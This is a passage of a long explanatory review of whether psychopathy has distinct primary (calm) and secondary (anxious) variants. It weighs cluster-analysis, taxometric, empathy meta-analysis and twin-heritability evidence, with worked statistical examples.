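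The continuum view does better at explaining why secondary groups report so much abuse. Abuse makes children anxious whether or not they are callous, so any group selected for anxiety will contain more abused children. Suppose 10 percent of calm children and 30 percent of anxious children in the general population report abuse. If the figures among callous children are 15 and 35 percent, the gap is the same 20 points, and anxiety alone accounts for it. A 50-point gap among callous children would need another explanation, and the acquired route would be an obvious candidate. Researchers can make this comparison only if they include anxious children who are *not* callous. Comparing the two variants only with each other cannot show whether anxiety alone explains the gap.

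The continuum view would be weaker if callous, anxious people differed from others in ways that their callousness and anxiety, taken separately, did not predict. It would also be weaker if the distribution of anxiety among callous people had two peaks, especially if the low point between them fell at a similar level of anxiety across samples.

### More than two kinds

Ronald Blackburn's typology is an early and much-cited alternative to a simple pair. In the 1980s he analysed the answers of 300 violent men at Broadmoor and Rampton, two high-security psychiatric hospitals in England, to a personality inventory of 213 questions. He found four main types:

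- **Primary psychopaths** were impulsive, aggressive and outgoing, with no shyness.
- **Secondary psychopaths** were prone to anxiety, tension and low mood.
- **Controlled** men had strong command of their impulses and denied having aggressive feelings.
- **Inhibited** men were extremely withdrawn.

Blackburn selected the men for violence, not callousness. The two psychopathic types were most common among patients with personality disorders, and the controlled and inhibited types among those with more serious psychiatric illness. His typology therefore shows that violent men are a mixed population, but it includes only two kinds of psychopath. The four types also look rather like the corners of a square, with aggression along one side and social anxiety along the other, which is roughly what one would expect if both traits were continuous.

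Karpman's own scheme is better evidence for more than two routes than for exactly two. He divided his primary patients into an *aggressive-predatory* type, who took what they wanted from people, and a *passive-parasitic* type, who lived off them. His secondary category also covered different conditions, including hypomania and hysteria.

Later researchers have found groups beyond the primary and secondary ones. In 2010 Norman Poythress, John Edens and colleagues grouped offenders using a wide range of measures. As Edens, Magyar and colleagues (2013) recount, they found the primary and secondary groups they had predicted, a non-psychopathic group, and an unexpected group of "fearful" psychopathic offenders. If some psychopathic offenders are fearful without fitting the secondary profile, a simple division into calm and anxious is incomplete. Lehmann and colleagues found four classes in their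 Berlin sample of violent offenders, including a "callous-conning" one, and describe the support for two subtypes across studies as "far from uniform".

The number of groups may also depend on whom researchers study. Green, in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (2026), points out that much of the early research used male prisoners. In women, the same traits may show up as manipulation and emotional detachment within relationships, with less open aggression, so a typology based on male prisoners could leave these women out.

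Researchers can easily produce more groups, though. Adding a measure of fear, intelligence or drug use can split an existing group in two, and a large enough sample will support many fine divisions. In *Psychopathic Personality or Personalities?*, Skeem, Poythress and colleagues (2003) set a reasonable standard, which is that variants are worth having if researchers can identify them reliably and they improve understanding and treatment. An extra group that failed to reappear in new samples would not meet this standard. Neither would a group of fearful offenders with the same childhoods and the same reactions to distress as the secondary group, because the two groups would not need separate names.

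### Whether there is an emotional deficit at all

All the positions so far assume that at least some callous people respond too weakly to others. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto Mississauga, thinks the evidence for this is poor. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that people diagnosed with psychopathy do not "reliably lack empathy or impulse control" and are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis.

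Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises his best evidence, a systematic review he published with three colleagues in 2025. They gathered 66 studies from 1980 to 2023 that had given empathy tests to people with scores on the PCL-R or a related checklist, 5,711 people in all. Some tests were questionnaires about the person's own empathy, and others asked people to name the emotions in faces or videos. Of the 1,672 statistical results reported, 1,490 (89 percent) showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy.

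The review covers people whom clinicians had rated, so it is directly relevant to prisons and courts. It also suggests a possible flaw in the PCL-R. Lack of empathy is one of the checklist's items, so a rater has typically already judged a high scorer to be unempathic. If that person then does as well as everyone else on an empathy test, either the test is poor or the rater was wrong. Larsen and his colleagues suspect the rater was wrong, partly because other research has found that clinicians struggle to score empathy and remorse consistently.

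Larsen extends the argument beyond empathy tests, noting in a philosophical paper that psychopathic people differ only subtly from others in their moral judgements, which is hard to reconcile with a profound emotional impairment. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes his claim that measurements of sweating, heart rate and brain activity also contradict the idea that psychopathic people have shallow emotions. She concludes that people who do terrible things may know exactly what their victims feel "and still do not care".

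Researchers who do find deficits have drawn on large samples. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 sets of results from 142,692 people. It separated *affective empathy* (sharing another person's feelings) from *cognitive empathy* (working out what those feelings are). People high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. The affective gap is real but modest, since about a third of the psychopathic group would still score above the comparison group's average. The callous traits in particular correlated with affective empathy at −0.34 to −0.46.

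One review found almost nothing and the other a clear deficit, partly because Larsen's team counted significant results instead of estimating the size of the difference. They had good reasons, because so many studies had left out results or reported them incompletely that about half the data for an estimate would have been missing or guesswork. But counting significant results can miss real differences. The studies averaged only 87 people, and a study of that size comparing two equal groups would miss a true gap of 0.40 more than half the time. Even with no deficit, chance should make about 5 percent of the 1,672 results significant, or 84, but 182 were significant.

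Larsen's team have a strong answer to the objection that small studies missed a real deficit. If they had, studies with more statistical power should have found it more often, but 89 percent of the results from those studies were null, compared with 81 percent from the low-powered studies. We would expect this pattern if some of the positive findings were flukes that were published because they were positive.

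One weakness of the meta-analysis by Campos and colleagues is that much research on psychopathy outside prisons uses questionnaires to measure both psychopathy and empathy. Someone who agrees that other people's problems don't bother him will score high on callousness in one questionnaire and low on empathy in the other, so the correlation between them may only show that people answered consistently.

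The choice of comparison group also matters. Campos and colleagues found that antisocial people in general scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy. A psychopathic prisoner who reads faces as well as other prisoners do may therefore still read them worse than most people outside prison. Many of Larsen's null results could mean only that psychopathic prisoners are no less empathic than other prisoners, not that their empathy is normal.

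Green, a forensic psychologist who replied to Larsen, blames the tests. Naming the emotion in a photograph is very different from caring about someone you would gain by hurting. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) cites a count of 43 definitions of empathy in the research literature, so two "empathy tests" may have little in common. Green also suggests that psychopathic people may have basic empathy and switch it off when it suits them.

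That last suggestion defends the concept of psychopathy but weakens the two-route theory, because the inherited route is supposed to produce people who respond weakly to distress, not people who respond normally and can stop at will. The suggestion could also be used to explain away any result, unless researchers test it by comparing what people feel spontaneously with what they feel when asked to empathise.

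Supporters of two routes can better reply that the PCL-R does not measure anxiety, so a sample of high scorers mixes the two variants. If the calm ones react weakly to distress and the anxious ones react strongly, the average could be normal even if few people in the sample responded normally. This would explain Larsen's null results. Larsen's case would be much stronger if studies that separated the variants still found normal responses in the calm group, especially on bodily and brain measures, which do not depend on honest answers. Weak responses in the calm group that held up across large studies would count heavily against him.

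### Where the views disagree

The table gives each view's answer to the four questions that the evidence has to settle.

| View | Are the two groups real? | Do their causes differ? | Do their responses to distress differ? | Do they need different treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | Yes | Yes, one mainly inherited and one mainly acquired | Yes, weak only in the primary group | Yes |
| Different disorder | Yes, but only the primary group is psychopathic | Yes | Yes | Yes, treat the other disorder |
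| Continuum | No, the boundary is arbitrary | Only by degree | Only by degree | Only by degree, according to each person's problems |
| More than two kinds | Partly, but each may contain several | Yes, and there are more than two sets | They may also differ within each group | Two treatments may not be enough |
| Larsen's scepticism | Doubtful | There may be no inherited deficit to explain | No reliable deficit in either | No special treatment for psychopathy |

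The first two rows are nearly the same, so experiments can do little to decide between them. Evidence about distress is most useful for judging Larsen's view. The continuum view depends more on whether anxiety has a natural dividing line among callous people, and whether the two traits together have an effect that neither has alone.

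## Do cluster analyses find two kinds of callous people?

When researchers measure callousness and anxiety in the same people and use a computer to sort them into groups, they usually find one calm callous group and one anxious one. This is weaker evidence that the variants are real than supporters of the two-route theory take it to be. The usual method can split people into groups even when they differ only by degree, and the anxious group often fails to appear when researchers leave anxiety out of the analysis.

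### How model-based clustering works

Most of these studies use model-based clustering, a family of methods that includes latent profile analysis. It assumes that the sample is a mixture of groups, and that scores within each group follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. With two groups and one measure, such as anxiety, this formula gives how common a score *x* should be:

f(x) = w₁ N(x; m₁, s₁) + w₂ N(x; m₂, s₂)

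N(x; m, s) is the height at *x* of a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the sample, so they add up to 1. With four measures, each group has four means and four standard deviations.

At the start nobody knows what the groups look like or who belongs to them. The computer works out both by repeated correction:

1. It starts from a guess about each group's size, mean and standard deviation.
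2. For every person, it calculates the probability of belonging to each group if the guess were right.
3. It recalculates the sizes, means and standard deviations, counting someone who is 70 percent likely to be in a group as 0.7 of a member.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the analysis finds a calm group with 70 percent of the sample and a mean anxiety of 40, and an anxious group with 30 percent and a mean of 65, each with a standard deviation of 10. A prisoner who scores 55 is closer to the anxious mean. At 55, the calm group's curve has fallen to 0.32 of its peak height and the anxious group's to 0.61. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 0.23 and 0.18, so his probability of being in the anxious group is 0.18 / (0.23 + 0.18), or 44 percent. He is assigned to the calm group because it is much larger.

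Researchers usually assign each person to their most likely group and then compare the groups, which hides how uncertain those assignments are. In the Dutch school study by Zwaanswijk and colleagues, each group's members had an average probability of 0.84 to 0.93 of belonging to it. So even if the model was exactly right, 7 to 16 percent of each group probably belonged in a different group.

The researchers also have to choose the number of groups. An extra group practically always improves the fit, so they need a way to penalise it. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

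BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

*L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores would be if the model were true. *p* is the number of estimated quantities, and *n* is the number of people. Researchers prefer the model with the lowest BIC.

In *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025) sorted 1,438 men in an American county jail by their scores on the four PCL-R facets. Each extra group required nine more estimates (four means, four measures of spread and one group size). This added a penalty of about 65 points per group, which is nine times the natural logarithm of 1,438 (7.27).

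| Number of groups | −2 ln L | Estimates (p) | Penalty (p ln n) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,861.2 | 26 | 189.0 | 15,050.2 |
| 4 | 14,748.8 | 35 | 254.5 | 15,003.3 |
| 5 | 14,698.3 | 44 | 319.9 | 15,018.2 |

Adding a fourth group improved the fit by 112 points, more than the BIC's penalty for the extra parameters. A fifth group improved it by only about 50, which was less than the penalty, so the BIC favoured four groups.

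### One distribution that looks like two groups

The BIC compares different numbers of bell curves. It does not test whether the scores came from bell curves in the first place, and psychological scores often don't. Suppose 200 callous men take an anxiety test scored from 0 to 9, with these results:

| Anxiety score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
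| Number of men | 8 | 28 | 46 | 44 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The men's anxiety scores have a single peak at 2 and a long tail of higher scores, with no dip to suggest a boundary. A bell curve is symmetric, so a single one fits these scores badly, with a BIC of 837.7. Two curves with equal spread lower the BIC to 825.4, and a third would raise it to at least 831. The model with the lowest BIC therefore has two groups, one with 82 percent of the men and a mean of 2.5, and the other with 18 percent and a mean of 6.2.

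The second curve may only fill in the tail of the first, but the scores also fit two real groups, and this analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. A 12-point difference in BIC would normally count as very strong evidence for two groups over one, and a researcher could easily report the two curves as a primary majority and a secondary minority.

Questionnaires about anxiety, trauma and psychiatric symptoms often produce this shape, because most people report few problems and a minority report many.

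### Groups among adult prisoners

In *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure* (2004), Hicks, Markon and colleagues analysed the personalities of 96 male prisoners with high PCL-R scores (30 or more). The best model had two groups. The "emotionally stable" men rarely felt stressed and enjoyed being dominant. The "aggressive" men had strong negative emotions, weak self-control and little closeness to other people.

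Cox, Edens and colleagues (2013) add in *Using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to identify subtypes of antisocial personality disorder* that the aggressive men reported more anxiety, more fights and an earlier first arrest. The questionnaire used by Hicks's team had a scale for how easily a person becomes tense and worried. This is much the same as anxiety, although anxiety was not formally one of the measures the team used for sorting.

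In 2007, Jennifer Skeem and her colleagues included anxiety as a variable in their cluster analysis of 123 violent men, selected from 367 in Swedish prisons because they scored 29 or more on the PCL-R. The two groups differed in anxiety but hardly at all in their PCL-R profiles. According to Cox and colleagues, the secondary group had somewhat lower psychopathy scores. Its members were also more irritable and withdrawn, with more borderline traits and serious mental illness. Some versions of the theory predict that they would also be more impulsive and less narcissistic than the primary group, but they were neither.

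A study that includes less psychopathic people can reveal whether the calm–anxious split is special to psychopathy. Swogger and Kosson (2007), in *Identifying Subtypes of Criminal Psychopaths*, did this with 258 white inmates of a county jail, to see whether they could repeat an earlier study of 200 inmates. They used psychopathy ratings together with measures of anxiety, drinking and drug use. There were four groups:

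| | Lower anxiety | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychopathic** | primary | secondary, with serious drug problems |
| **Not psychopathic** | "low-psychopathology criminals" | "criminals with negative affect" |

Swogger and Kosson took this as confirmation of the two subtypes, and the earlier study had found a similar pair. But anxiety divided the ordinary criminals as well as the psychopathic ones, and nobody proposes that ordinary criminals come in primary and secondary forms with separate origins. If the continuum view is right, a cluster analysis that sorts the inmates into a few groups could produce much the same four.

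The most elaborate of the adult studies is the 2010 analysis by Norman Poythress, John Edens and colleagues, which produced the unexpected "fearful" group. Cox and colleagues describe it in detail. The sample was 691 men from prisons and court-ordered drug treatment, all with a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder. The researchers entered nine measures:

- three of the PCL-R facets, leaving out the antisocial one because it overlaps with the diagnosis
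- anxiety
- harm avoidance, a preference for staying out of danger
- three aspects of sensitivity to reward
- childhood abuse and trauma

| Group | Men | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 141 | high interpersonal and affective scores; sensitive to reward |
| Secondary | 153 | high anxiety and childhood trauma; moderate interpersonal and affective scores |
| Fearful | 190 | psychopathic interpersonal style; high harm avoidance |
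| Not psychopathic | 195 | no marked interpersonal or affective traits, anxiety or trauma |

The secondary men had only moderate scores for callousness, so they are not a clear example of people who are both highly callous and highly anxious. Their high level of childhood trauma is also less informative than it seems, because trauma was one of the nine measures used to form the groups. The fearful men outnumbered both the primary and the secondary men.

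Cox and colleagues then tried to recover the same groups from a self-report questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, but it classified the original men poorly. The new groups still differed in roughly the expected ways, and in a separate sample of prison inmates, those classified as secondary had the highest rate of aggressive misconduct. The classification of individual men seems to carry over from one instrument to another less well than the general distinction between calm and anxious offenders, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a treatment based on a prisoner's variant.

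Women show a similar division. Hicks, Vaidyanathan and Patrick (2010), in *Validating female psychopathy subtypes*, sorted female prisoners by personality and found 39 secondary and 31 primary psychopaths. The secondary women had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more suicide attempts, began offending earlier and were more violent. The primary women committed many crimes, especially nonviolent ones, but had few psychiatric problems. They had also lived through substantial trauma, so a traumatic past did not distinguish the two groups, though it may have affected the secondary women more.

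### Groups among adolescents

In 2013, Kahn, Frick and colleagues looked for the two kinds outside prisons in *Distinguishing Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits Among Adolescents*. They studied 272 patients aged 11 to 18 at an American community mental health service, most of them Black and nearly all from low-income families. A cluster analysis grouped the patients by four measures: callous-unemotional (CU) traits, anxiety and depression, exposure to traumatic events, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Parents and adolescents both rated the CU traits, but only the adolescents reported on the other three measures.

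| | Primary (85) | Secondary (91) | "Anxious-conduct" (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU traits (0–12) | 7.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Anxiety and depression | 51.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Exposure to trauma | 5.3 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Post-traumatic symptoms | 3.7 | 17.3 | 15.7 |

This looks close to what the theory predicts, with two equally callous groups, one calm and one anxious. But standard scores on the anxiety scale can't go below 50. The primary group had a mean of 51.6 and a standard deviation of only 2.8, so most of its members must have scored at or near the minimum. The secondary group's standard deviation was 10.3. We would expect one group bunched at the bottom and another spread widely above it if the method had cut a skewed distribution in two, as it did with the 200 imaginary men. The other three measures also shaped these groups, so skew is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

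Parents also rated their children's anxiety, which provides a useful check because the cluster analysis did not use those ratings. The parents still rated the secondary group as more anxious than the primary group, but the difference shrank from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.4. Interviewers who had not seen the questionnaires judged the primary adolescents less credible than the others. Some of the "calm" group may therefore have been denying their problems, since an adolescent who denied any fear, nightmares or violence at home would look like a primary case.

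Kahn and colleagues also included anxious adolescents who were not especially callous, a comparison group that most studies lack. These adolescents were almost as anxious as the secondary group, but case records and interviews showed physical abuse in only 16 percent of them, compared with 31 percent of the secondary group. For sexual abuse, the figures were 16 and 36 percent. So anxiety alone does not explain why the secondary group had suffered more abuse.

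The clustering used exposure to trauma as one of its four measures, though, so it would tend to group the most traumatised adolescents together. The differences between the groups persisted when the researchers removed the items about abuse from the trauma questionnaire, which only partly solves this problem because the questionnaire still covered violence and other frightening events. But the method could have produced a large group of anxious, traumatised adolescents with low CU traits, and it did not. That is modest evidence of a real link between trauma and callousness, at least among anxious patients. However, the CU measure was poor. Its six items did not correlate well with one another, and parents and children barely agreed on the answers (a correlation of 0.15).

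Zwaanswijk and colleagues had a much larger sample, 2,855 pupils at Dutch vocational schools, and entered only anxiety and three dimensions of psychopathy. They had predicted four groups but found five. In one group, 302 pupils were high in psychopathic traits and low in anxiety, and in another, 219 were high in both. The rest were anxious but not psychopathic (183), low on everything (1,260), or slightly above average in psychopathic traits (889). The last group is what one might expect if psychopathic traits vary gradually from low to high and the analysis divides that range into groups.

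The clearest failure to find the pair came from boys in detention, where psychopathic traits are common and the variants ought to be easy to spot. *Psychopathy in detained boys* (2018) also used three dimensions of psychopathy and anxiety, in one sample of 847 boys and another of 749. Both samples produced four classes:

- a control class
- a class with high anxiety
- a class with moderate psychopathy
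- a class with high psychopathy

The analysis found a separate class of anxious boys, but anxiety did not divide the most psychopathic boys into two groups. Adding measures of depression, anger, maltreatment and past arrests did not reveal primary and secondary variants either. The highly psychopathic boys did, however, have a higher risk of later nonviolent arrest than the anxious or moderate boys.

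This does not prove that the highly psychopathic boys were all alike, because the BIC's penalty makes it hard to divide a small class even when its members differ. But the study had two large samples, the right measurements and a population with many callous boys, and the second sample largely reproduced the results of the first.

Most of the youth literature is more favourable to the distinction. Craig, Goulter and Moretti (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Primary and Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits and Psychopathy Variants*, carried out the first systematic review of the variants in people under 18. They concluded that the findings support the distinction and that the two groups differ clinically, for example in maltreatment and aggression. Whether the variants can be told apart may depend on age. *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* cites evidence that they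 can be by age three, but also a recent study that distinguished them in school-aged children and not in preschoolers.

The review shows that researchers can often sort callous young people into two groups that differ in useful ways. It does not settle whether the groups are natural kinds, because the usual method groups people by CU traits along with anxiety, trauma or both. Mixing anxiety and trauma is also a problem because FemNAT-CD, a European study of conduct disorder, found that they identify different children.

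### What happens without anxiety

One objection is that this result is circular, because a cluster analysis can only form groups that differ on the measures it uses. If it uses only psychopathy and anxiety scores and finds two equally psychopathic groups, those groups must differ in anxiety.

The objection is right about that, but including anxiety in the analysis does not always produce the two variants, as the detained boys show. The analysis could also have produced a single callous group with varying levels of anxiety, or divided the callous people by impulsivity. Finding a calm group and an anxious group is therefore a result, but a weak one, because any skew in the anxiety scores makes this split more likely.

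A better test is to leave anxiety out of the sorting and compare the groups' anxiety afterwards. In the prison research that Graupman and colleagues reviewed, studies that sorted offenders partly by anxiety or other psychiatric measures commonly found a secondary group, while studies that used only psychopathy scores often did not. Large studies using only those scores typically found four groups: men who scored high on everything, men who scored low on everything, "callous-conning" men, and men with a mainly antisocial lifestyle.

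In one of the exceptions, a team sorted men with PCL-R scores of 25 or more without using anxiety as a variable, and found two groups that it called primary and secondary. But the secondary men had lower interpersonal and affective scores and higher antisocial scores than the primary men, so the labels correspond to Factor 1 and Factor 2, not to calm and anxious people who are equally callous.

Graupman and colleagues used only PCL-R facets to sort the 574 men in their own data who scored 27 or more. They then checked the men's scores on a questionnaire about anxiety and other negative emotions.

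| Group | Men | Mean PCL-R total | Affective score | Mean anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 222 | 30.7 | fairly high | 65.2 |
| Antisocial-lifestyle | 212 | 29.4 | lowest | 73.0 |
| Explosive | 140 | 35.4 | highest | 72.9 |

The manipulative men were reliably calmer than the antisocial-lifestyle men, and this time the groups had not been defined by that difference. This is the best reply to the charge of circularity. An earlier study of men with similar PCL-R scores found much the same pattern. Negative emotion was highest in a group that was highly antisocial but relatively low in callousness.

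But neither study found the secondary variant that the theory requires, anxious people who are as callous as the calm ones. The antisocial-lifestyle men were anxious but less callous. The explosive men came closer, since they had the highest affective scores and were about as anxious as the antisocial-lifestyle group. However, they were also the most psychopathic men in the jail, which fits poorly with a theory in which the purest cases are typically calm. Their anxiety also did not differ reliably from that of either other group, so their results support only tentative conclusions.

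Selecting only high scorers can alone create groups. A man with 3 of the 10 points on the antisocial facet needs 24 of the remaining 30 to reach a total of 27, so he has to be unusually manipulative, callous or irresponsible. A man with all 10 antisocial points needs only 17 of the other 30. Among men above the cut-off, low antisocial scores will therefore tend to go with high scores elsewhere, even if the facets are unrelated or positively related in the whole jail. This could explain part of the contrast between "manipulative" and "antisocial-lifestyle" psychopaths. The raters also agreed poorly within this narrow range about the affective facet, the one closest to callousness.

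A person's variant should not depend on who else is in the sample, but in one study it did for the most psychopathic inmates. When Graupman and colleagues sorted all 1,438 inmates, 293 men formed a "prototypical psychopathy" group that was high on every facet. When they removed the men who scored below 27 and sorted again, those 293 were split across three groups, with 127 in the explosive group, 114 in the antisocial-lifestyle group and 52 in the manipulative group. By contrast, 135 of the 138 remaining callous-conning men stayed together in the manipulative group.

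Changing the statistical model can have an even larger effect. Ordinary latent profile analysis can represent a broad range of severity only by adding groups. In 2020 Andreas Mokros and colleagues used a *factor mixture model*, which also lets people within a group differ by degree. Graupman and colleagues report that an ordinary model of the same offenders gave five groups. The factor mixture model fitted better with only two, psychopathic or antisocial offenders and everyone else, and no subtypes of psychopathy. Nobody has repeated this in other samples. The data also contained only psychopathy scores, so the result is more relevant to groups based on the PCL-R than to a division by anxiety.

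### Do the groups differ in anything else?

The variants differ on measures that the researchers did not use to form the clusters, which suggests that they are more than a convenient way to divide up anxiety scores. The secondary men in Skeem's study had more borderline traits and mental illness, the secondary women had made more suicide attempts, and the parents of the secondary adolescents in the study by Kahn and colleagues reported more physical aggression.

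Most of these differences are what we would expect of anxious people in general. Anxious prisoners who are not psychopathic are also more likely to be withdrawn, depressed and suicidal. Dividing callous people at any level of anxiety would therefore produce two groups that differed in these ways, and the division would look well validated.

Aggression is a better test, because it isn't a standard part of being anxious, but the results conflict. Swogger and Kosson found that the primary group had more charges for violent crime than any other group, while among the women studied by Hicks and colleagues, the secondary group was more violent. The results also depend on who is reporting. The secondary adolescents described themselves as crueller and more impulsive than the primary adolescents did, but their parents saw no difference between the two groups on either trait.

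The most important test would be to predict an outcome such as violence from continuous scores for callousness and anxiety, then see whether adding the product of the two scores improves the prediction. If it does not, people who are both callous and anxious are about as violent as their callousness and anxiety would separately predict, and identifying them as a secondary variant adds nothing to the prediction. Comparing two clusters cannot show whether the combination matters beyond the separate effects of the two traits.

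### Tests for a true category

Taxometric methods test for a boundary directly, but they also have trouble with skewed scores, because a small category and a single skewed scale can produce the same curves. To address this, Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, generated one artificial data set with a true category and another that varied only by degree, then checked which looked more like the real scores.

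Guay and colleagues analyzed PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male offenders in North American prisons, of whom 927 scored 30 or more. Psychopathy as a whole varied by degree, and so did its components. Earlier studies had reported a category, but Guay and colleagues found problems with each of them. One team had added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample made up mostly of ordinary schoolchildren, to improve the odds of detecting a psychopathic category. Mixing two very different populations can create a gap in the scores that neither population has on its own. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* found that CU traits in young people also varied by degree.

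These results do not rule out a boundary between calm and anxious psychopathic people, but they undermine the usual interpretation of clusters. Latent profile analysis of checklist scores produces four or five tidy groups, but when researchers use the same checklist to test for a category, they find no sign of one, so the groups look tidy at least partly because of the method.

Guay's solution would also work for the variants. Researchers could simulate people whose callousness and anxiety vary smoothly, with the same skew and correlations as the real scores, and run the usual cluster analysis. If the simulated sample also divided into primary and secondary psychopaths, the division in the real sample would not be evidence of two kinds. The two-kinds interpretation would be much harder to dismiss if only the real sample divided.

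The two routes could exist even if the two groups are not sharply separated. Genetic and environmental influences on callousness might change gradually as anxiety rises, and researchers can use twin studies to test for this without first choosing a cutoff between calm and anxious people.

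## Do genes and maltreatment contribute differently to the two variants?

Genes contribute heavily to callousness in calm children, and apparently in anxious ones too. Some evidence from twins suggests that non-genetic influences matter more as anxiety rises, but nobody has shown that those influences are abuse. When researchers divide callous young people into anxious and calm groups, both usually report more maltreatment than ordinary children, but results conflict on whether the anxious group suffered more.

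### How twins separate genes from environment

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins are, that suggests genes are involved.

Researchers split the differences between children into three parts. The genetic part is A. The *shared environment*, C, is whatever makes twins alike apart from their genes. The *nonshared environment*, E, is whatever makes them differ, and it includes measurement error. The three parts add up to 1, and the twins' correlations depend on the first two:

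identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, so heritability is twice the difference between the correlations. Tomlinson and colleagues published both correlations for CU traits in their American and British samples.

| | American twins | British twins |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins' correlation | 0.46 | 0.65 |
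| Fraternal twins' correlation | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Genetic (twice the difference) | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Nonshared (1 minus the identical correlation) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Shared (the remainder) | −0.06 | 0.09 |

A share of the differences can't be negative, so the American figure of −0.06 means that the shared environment had no detectable effect. Fitting the model properly, with that share set to zero, gave 0.51 for genes and 0.49 for the nonshared environment. The fitted British figures were 0.59 for genes, 0.07 for the shared environment and 0.34 for the nonshared environment.

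The calculation assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect callousness. If they do, the heritability estimate is too high. High heritability also doesn't make a trait unchangeable. Dahoun, Peel and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environment influences on childhood victimization*, give the example of phenylketonuria, an entirely genetic disorder whose symptoms a special diet can prevent.

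### Callous seven-year-olds with and without anxiety

The most direct test of the two-route theory is to calculate heritability separately for calm and anxious callous children. Humayun, Kahn and colleagues (2013) did this in *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, using teachers' ratings of British twins. Of the children in the top 10 percent for callous-unemotional (CU) traits, 627 had ordinary levels of anxiety and 119 were also in the top 10 percent for anxiety.

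The calm callous children scored about two standard deviations above average on callousness. Their identical twins were 73 percent as far above average, and their fraternal twins 35 percent. Doubling the difference between those percentages gives a heritability estimate of 76 percent, and the fitted model gave 0.75, so genes account for about three-quarters of the gap between these children and the average child.

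For the anxious children, the figures were 72 percent for identical twins and 39 percent for fraternal twins, and heritability was 0.66. This was not significantly different from the heritability of 0.75 in the other group, and the shared environment had no significant effect in either group.

If anxious callousness were a phenocopy, an environmentally caused copy of the inherited kind, its heritability should be low. The estimate of 0.66 therefore counts against the theory. But with so few anxious children, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.95, so the study could easily have missed a large difference in heritability between the variants. The study also sampled ordinary seven-year-olds, few of whom were likely to have suffered severe abuse. If the acquired variant develops only after years of violence, very few of these children could have had it.

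Humayun and colleagues suggest that some of the anxious callous children may have inherited separate vulnerabilities to callousness and anxiety. Others may have become anxious because their bad behaviour kept getting them into trouble. In either case, the anxiety would not be a sign that the callousness had a different origin.

### Letting genetic influence vary with anxiety

Tomlinson and colleagues used every child in their samples instead of only the most callous ones. Their model lets the genetic and nonshared parts grow or shrink as anxiety rises. Leaving out the shared environment, the amount of variation in CU traits at a given level of anxiety is:

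variation = (a + a₁M)² + (e + e₁M)²

*M* is the child's anxiety, scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score in the sample. The first bracket is the genetic part and the second is the nonshared part. If a₁ is negative, genetic influence falls as anxiety rises, and if e₁ is positive, nonshared influence rises with it.

In the British sample, the estimates were a = 0.87, a₁ = −0.22, e = 0.34 and e₁ = 0.87. For a child halfway up the anxiety scale, the genetic variance is (0.87 − 0.11)², or 0.58, and the nonshared environmental variance is (0.34 + 0.435)², or 0.60. Heritability at that level is 0.58/1.18, or 49 percent. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

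| Sample | Anxiety | Genetic part | Nonshared part | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | lowest | 0.49 | 0.38 | 56% |
| American | halfway | 0.32 | 0.90 | 26% |
| British | lowest | 0.76 | 0.12 | 87% |
| British | halfway | 0.58 | 0.60 | 49% |

In both samples the heritability falls by half or nearly half, mostly because nonshared influence grows. In the British sample, the genetic part shrinks by about a quarter while the nonshared part becomes five times as large. Anxious children seem to have nearly as much genetic variation in callousness as calm ones, plus a lot of other variation, so the fall in heritability is weaker support for two routes than it first appears.

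The fall in genetic influence is also uncertain. In the American sample it was not statistically significant. In the British sample, genetic influence rose with anxiety instead (a₁ = 0.63) when the researchers let the shared environment's influence vary with anxiety too. They attribute the reversal to unstable estimates, because it is hard to measure how a very small effect changes. That is plausible, since this version of the model makes the shared environment the largest influence among the least anxious children and almost irrelevant among moderately anxious ones.

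But the paper describes the fuller model as fitting only slightly, and not significantly, better than the model in the table, which does not match its own figures. The fuller model's BIC (lower is better) was 35,830, against 35,947 for the other, a very large difference. The rise in nonshared influence appeared in every version of the model, so that finding is much safer than the other.

Even the safer finding, that identical twins differ more in CU traits when they are anxious, concerns children in general. This could be because some anxious children are unusually kind compared with their twins, so it doesn't show that the most callous anxious children became callous through their environment. Humayun's team did look at the most callous children and found no clear difference. The two British results are compatible but not independent, because they come from the same national group of twins,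 rated by teachers in one study and parents in the other.

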